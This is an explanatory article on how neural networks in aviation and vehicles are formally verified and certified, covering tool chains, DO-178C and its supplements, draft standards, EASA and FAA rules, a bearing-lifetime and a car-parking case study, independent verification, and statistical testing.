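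### What the tool chains automate

Engineers can make mistakes at every step of this process, and they have to repeat several steps whenever they retrain a network. Vanderbilt University's ALC tool chain, designed for systems with learned components, keeps the architecture model, training data, trained networks, test results and safety argument in one project. It also records which data and settings produced each network, so engineers can tell which evidence they have to renew.

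The underwater vehicle from the first section shows how much such a project has to cover. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the vehicle's developers broke the mission down using GSN and bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard between its possible causes and its consequences. They had to verify the networks and also deal with faults, battery management, changes of plan and monitoring during operation.

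MathWorks, the company behind Simulink, sells tools for many of the same steps. Its verification library for neural networks computes bounds on a network's outputs and checks local robustness, reporting each result as "verified", "violated" or "unproven". Engineers can also simulate the network inside a Simulink model of the vehicle and link requirements to test results. They still have to derive the property to verify from the system requirement themselves.

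Architecture languages help with that derivation. AADL describes a system's hardware and software components and their connections. With its extension AGREE, engineers attach an assumption and a guarantee to each component, and a model checker tests whether the components' guarantees imply the system's guarantee. SysML v2, the new version of a widely used systems engineering language, has keywords for a requirement's assumptions, the conditions that must hold and the component that should satisfy the requirement. In both languages, the network is a black box with a contract, and a separate network verifier has to prove that the network satisfies it.

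*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes a project that combined several such tools for a spacecraft that grasps debris with a robotic arm. The engineers modelled the components in AADL and wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that gives restricted English sentences an exact meaning over time. They checked the requirements in advance with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and during operation with monitors. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation were harder to meet on physical hardware, and a proof based on the simulated arm would not have revealed this.

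### How aviation credits models and proofs

Aviation authorities already accept formal models and proofs as evidence for ordinary software. The main standard, DO-178C, requires developers to turn the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.

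The supplement DO-331 covers model-based development. A design model, such as the rules of the braking controller, can replace written low-level requirements, and simulating it can count towards verification. The developers still need requirements from outside the model, because otherwise they could only compare the model with itself. If they have qualified their code generator by demonstrating its reliability to the authority, they can omit some checks of the generated code.

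DO-333 covers formal methods and allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

Proofs about neural networks would have trouble meeting these conditions, because the usual file format for networks has no formal definition and many verifiers ignore the rounding in the running program. The verifier may also need qualification, because an error in it could hide a fault in the network. A small, verified proof checker would help, since it would be far easier to qualify than a verifier that relies on graphics processors and a commercial solver.

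### Requirements and weights

Tracing code to requirements shows that the programmers implemented every requirement and added nothing that wasn't required. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this link between documented requirements and the software's behaviour as part of the foundation of aviation software certification.

The link fails inside a trained network. The toy network from the first section computes z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), and no requirement explains why the weight is 3. A joint committee of the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. Its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists as a gap in current certification that the machine-developed detailed design is not directly traceable to functional needs.

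Measuring test coverage doesn't solve the problem. In ordinary software, code that no requirements-based test executes may be unintended. But a network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so one image may execute every line, whatever the weights are. Full coverage would then show almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

A proof restores part of the link between requirements and the network, since the braking property connects a requirement to all the weights at once, although it can't explain any one of them. But the proof doesn't show that everything the network does comes from a requirement. The same network might brake hard on an empty road whenever the speed is close to 13 metres per second. A reviewer would notice such a rule in hand-written code, but nobody would see it in the weights, and the verifier would find it only if someone wrote a property that forbids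 it.

The draft standard therefore defines a "machine-learning constituent", which contains the models and the data processing they need to run. Developers set requirements for the constituent in the usual way, but follow a separate process for the data and training inside it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, explains that a description of the constituent's operating conditions also guides how developers select, collect and prepare data. For example, a requirement to detect obstacles at dusk could lead developers to collect photographs taken at dusk and test the models on them.

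### The rules in late 2026

The rules for learned components in aviation are still unfinished, and the work on road vehicles and machinery is at different stages:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, responses pending | Trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation ended in August 2026 | Technical guidance on AI |
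| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management |
| FAA's roadmap | Version I | Principles and priorities |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI safety in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | In development | AI in safety-critical functions |

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing proposed rules for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will adapt this general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The latest concept paper goes further by adding reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during operation, according to EASA (2026).

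EASA tells applicants what they have to show but not how to show it. In its September 2026 overview for aviation authorities, it suggests asking how an applicant has verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". The overview lists robustness testing as evidence and doesn't mention formal proof. Werner notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use for EASA's objectives. A developer can therefore offer a proof, but has to persuade the agency of its value case by case.

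The draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 is behind schedule. After SAE members sent about 1,800 comments on an earlier version, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists publication for the end of December. The first edition covers only supervised learning, where developers train a network on examples with known answers, and excludes networks that keep learning in use. A study of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

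The first edition also excludes software whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The highest level it covers is level C, for failures with major effects. This cautious limit leaves out the functions for which a proof would be most valuable. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation describes the approach as performance-based, because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This reasoning is closer to statistical testing than to a proof over all inputs.

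The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out principles and priorities in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA says the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, as Unmanned Airspace reported in *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a review of verification methods since added to the US transport department's repository, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The project behind the review ended in September 2024, so it may not cover newer tools.

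For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety over the whole life of an AI component. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) focuses on verification and testing methods, but contains no mandatory requirements. A more specialised standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but engineers can't use it to decide whether a robustness property is enough for a particular vehicle.

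### Bearings and parking spaces

EASA has studied formal proof in a joint project with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* uses the example of a deep network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error doesn't directly affect flight control, but too high an estimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

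One aim of the project was to identify which formal methods could serve as an efficient means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a product meets the rules. The project used formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and whether it behaved as intended, and statistical techniques to assess the data. EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet a set of key objectives in its concept paper.

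Networks of this kind are within reach of current verifiers. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN decided every instance for the lifetime estimators that Collins contributed.

The second case is a parking controller for a simulated Audi e-tron. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues from the University of Genoa, Audi and a university in Madrid checked it with Marabou in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. The controller parks successfully in 96% of attempts. Its input covers five successive frames, each with 61 laser distance readings and some vehicle signals, for a total of 305 distance values. The paper doesn't give the number of layers or neurons.

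The team chose three difficult situations and defined two dangerous sets of commands for each, all with the brake practically released:

| Situation | First forbidden set | Second forbidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on both sides of the space | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard left | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard right |
| Car behind | Reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5 | Reverse, throttle at least 0.75 |
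| Two cars on the left | Forward, throttle at least 0.25, hard left | Reverse, throttle at least 0.25, hard right |

According to Marabou, the controller produced none of these six sets. But the proofs establish very little, because each situation is a single moment from a simulation. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. A network has only one output for a fixed input, so running it once on each situation would have answered the same question without a verifier.

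The choice of moments and commands also makes a good verdict more likely. All three moments come from successful parking attempts, which leaves out the 4% that failed. In the second situation, a throttle of 0.6 in reverse would drive the car towards the one behind it without violating either rule, because the forbidden ranges leave a gap between 0.5 and 0.75.

The tests with noise are more informative. Bellotti and colleagues randomly distorted the laser readings 1,000 times for each test. When they added random errors to the readings in the first situation, the controller accelerated hard to the left in 11% of cases. With stronger noise it often stood still, which would give the car time to hand control to the driver. These results are statistical, since Marabou only classified the controller's response to each noisy input. The study is a useful start as a benchmark for parking, but its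 six proofs would be weak evidence in a safety case.

### Approvals so far

No system in use is publicly known to have been approved on the basis of a formal proof about a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks, the most famous test case, were an early prototype, and the parking controller runs in a simulator. The bearing study only demonstrated a method.

A proof may well have supported a certification application somewhere without this becoming public. EASA's first concept papers are already used in certification projects, through special conditions that the agency sets for a particular product when the general rules don't cover it, and companies rarely publish the evidence they submit in such projects. Even if a proof has supported an application, that doesn't mean an authority accepted it as the main reason to approve the system.

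### Who checks the network?

In the parking study, as is common, the people who developed the network also chose the properties and ran the verifier. Developers tend to know which situations their network handles well, and they have a reason to stop looking for problems once a proof succeeds, though nothing suggests that these developers tried to make their controller look good.

Aviation's usual safeguard is independence. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out certain checks. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean applied this idea to machine learning in *CoDANN II* (2021), which describes a development process with a step called "independent data and learning verification". The University of York's guidance also calls for an independent examination of the performance and robustness that developers assessed during training.

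Independence would matter most for a network proof before anyone runs the verifier. An independent team could write the properties from the system requirements, choose the operating conditions and fix both before seeing any results. For the parking controller, the team could have included moments from failed attempts and closed the gap in the throttle ranges. Afterwards, it could repeat the proof on the delivered network file, preferably with a verifier that shares no code with the first.

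Independence is difficult to arrange and has limits. The second team needs the weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret, and enough knowledge of the application to recognise a missing property. The team may also depend on the developer for data or its fee. If both teams wrongly assume that the sensor error never exceeds 1 metre, the second team will not catch the mistake.

### The case for statistical evidence

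An outside tester doesn't need the weights to run a statistical test. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has partnered with the software firm QuantPi, whose platform treats an AI system as a black box and gives confidence limits for its measured performance. TÜV SÜD argues that it is difficult to model every environment a mobile or humanoid robot might encounter, and that statistics can support reliable conclusions from a limited number of tests. Both companies sell such services, but the argument is sound for networks that are too large to verify or whose task nobody can specify exactly.

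Whether testing alone can show that a system is safe enough depends on how rare failures must be. For large aeroplanes, a failure with major effects should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. To support that limit with 95% confidence, a system would have to operate for about 300,000 hours without such a failure. That would take one aircraft 34 years of continuous flight, or a hundred aircraft four months. For catastrophic failures, the limit is about one in a billion hours, so the test would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Testing alone is therefore conceivable at level C, the highest level the draft aviation standard covers, but not for the most critical functions.

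A safety case can combine proofs and tests. In the braking example, a proof covers the network's response to distance and speed, but tests are the only practical way to measure how often the sensor misses an obstacle. If the sensor is a camera with its own neural network, most of the risk may come from missed obstacles, and a stronger proof about the braking network would do little to reduce it.
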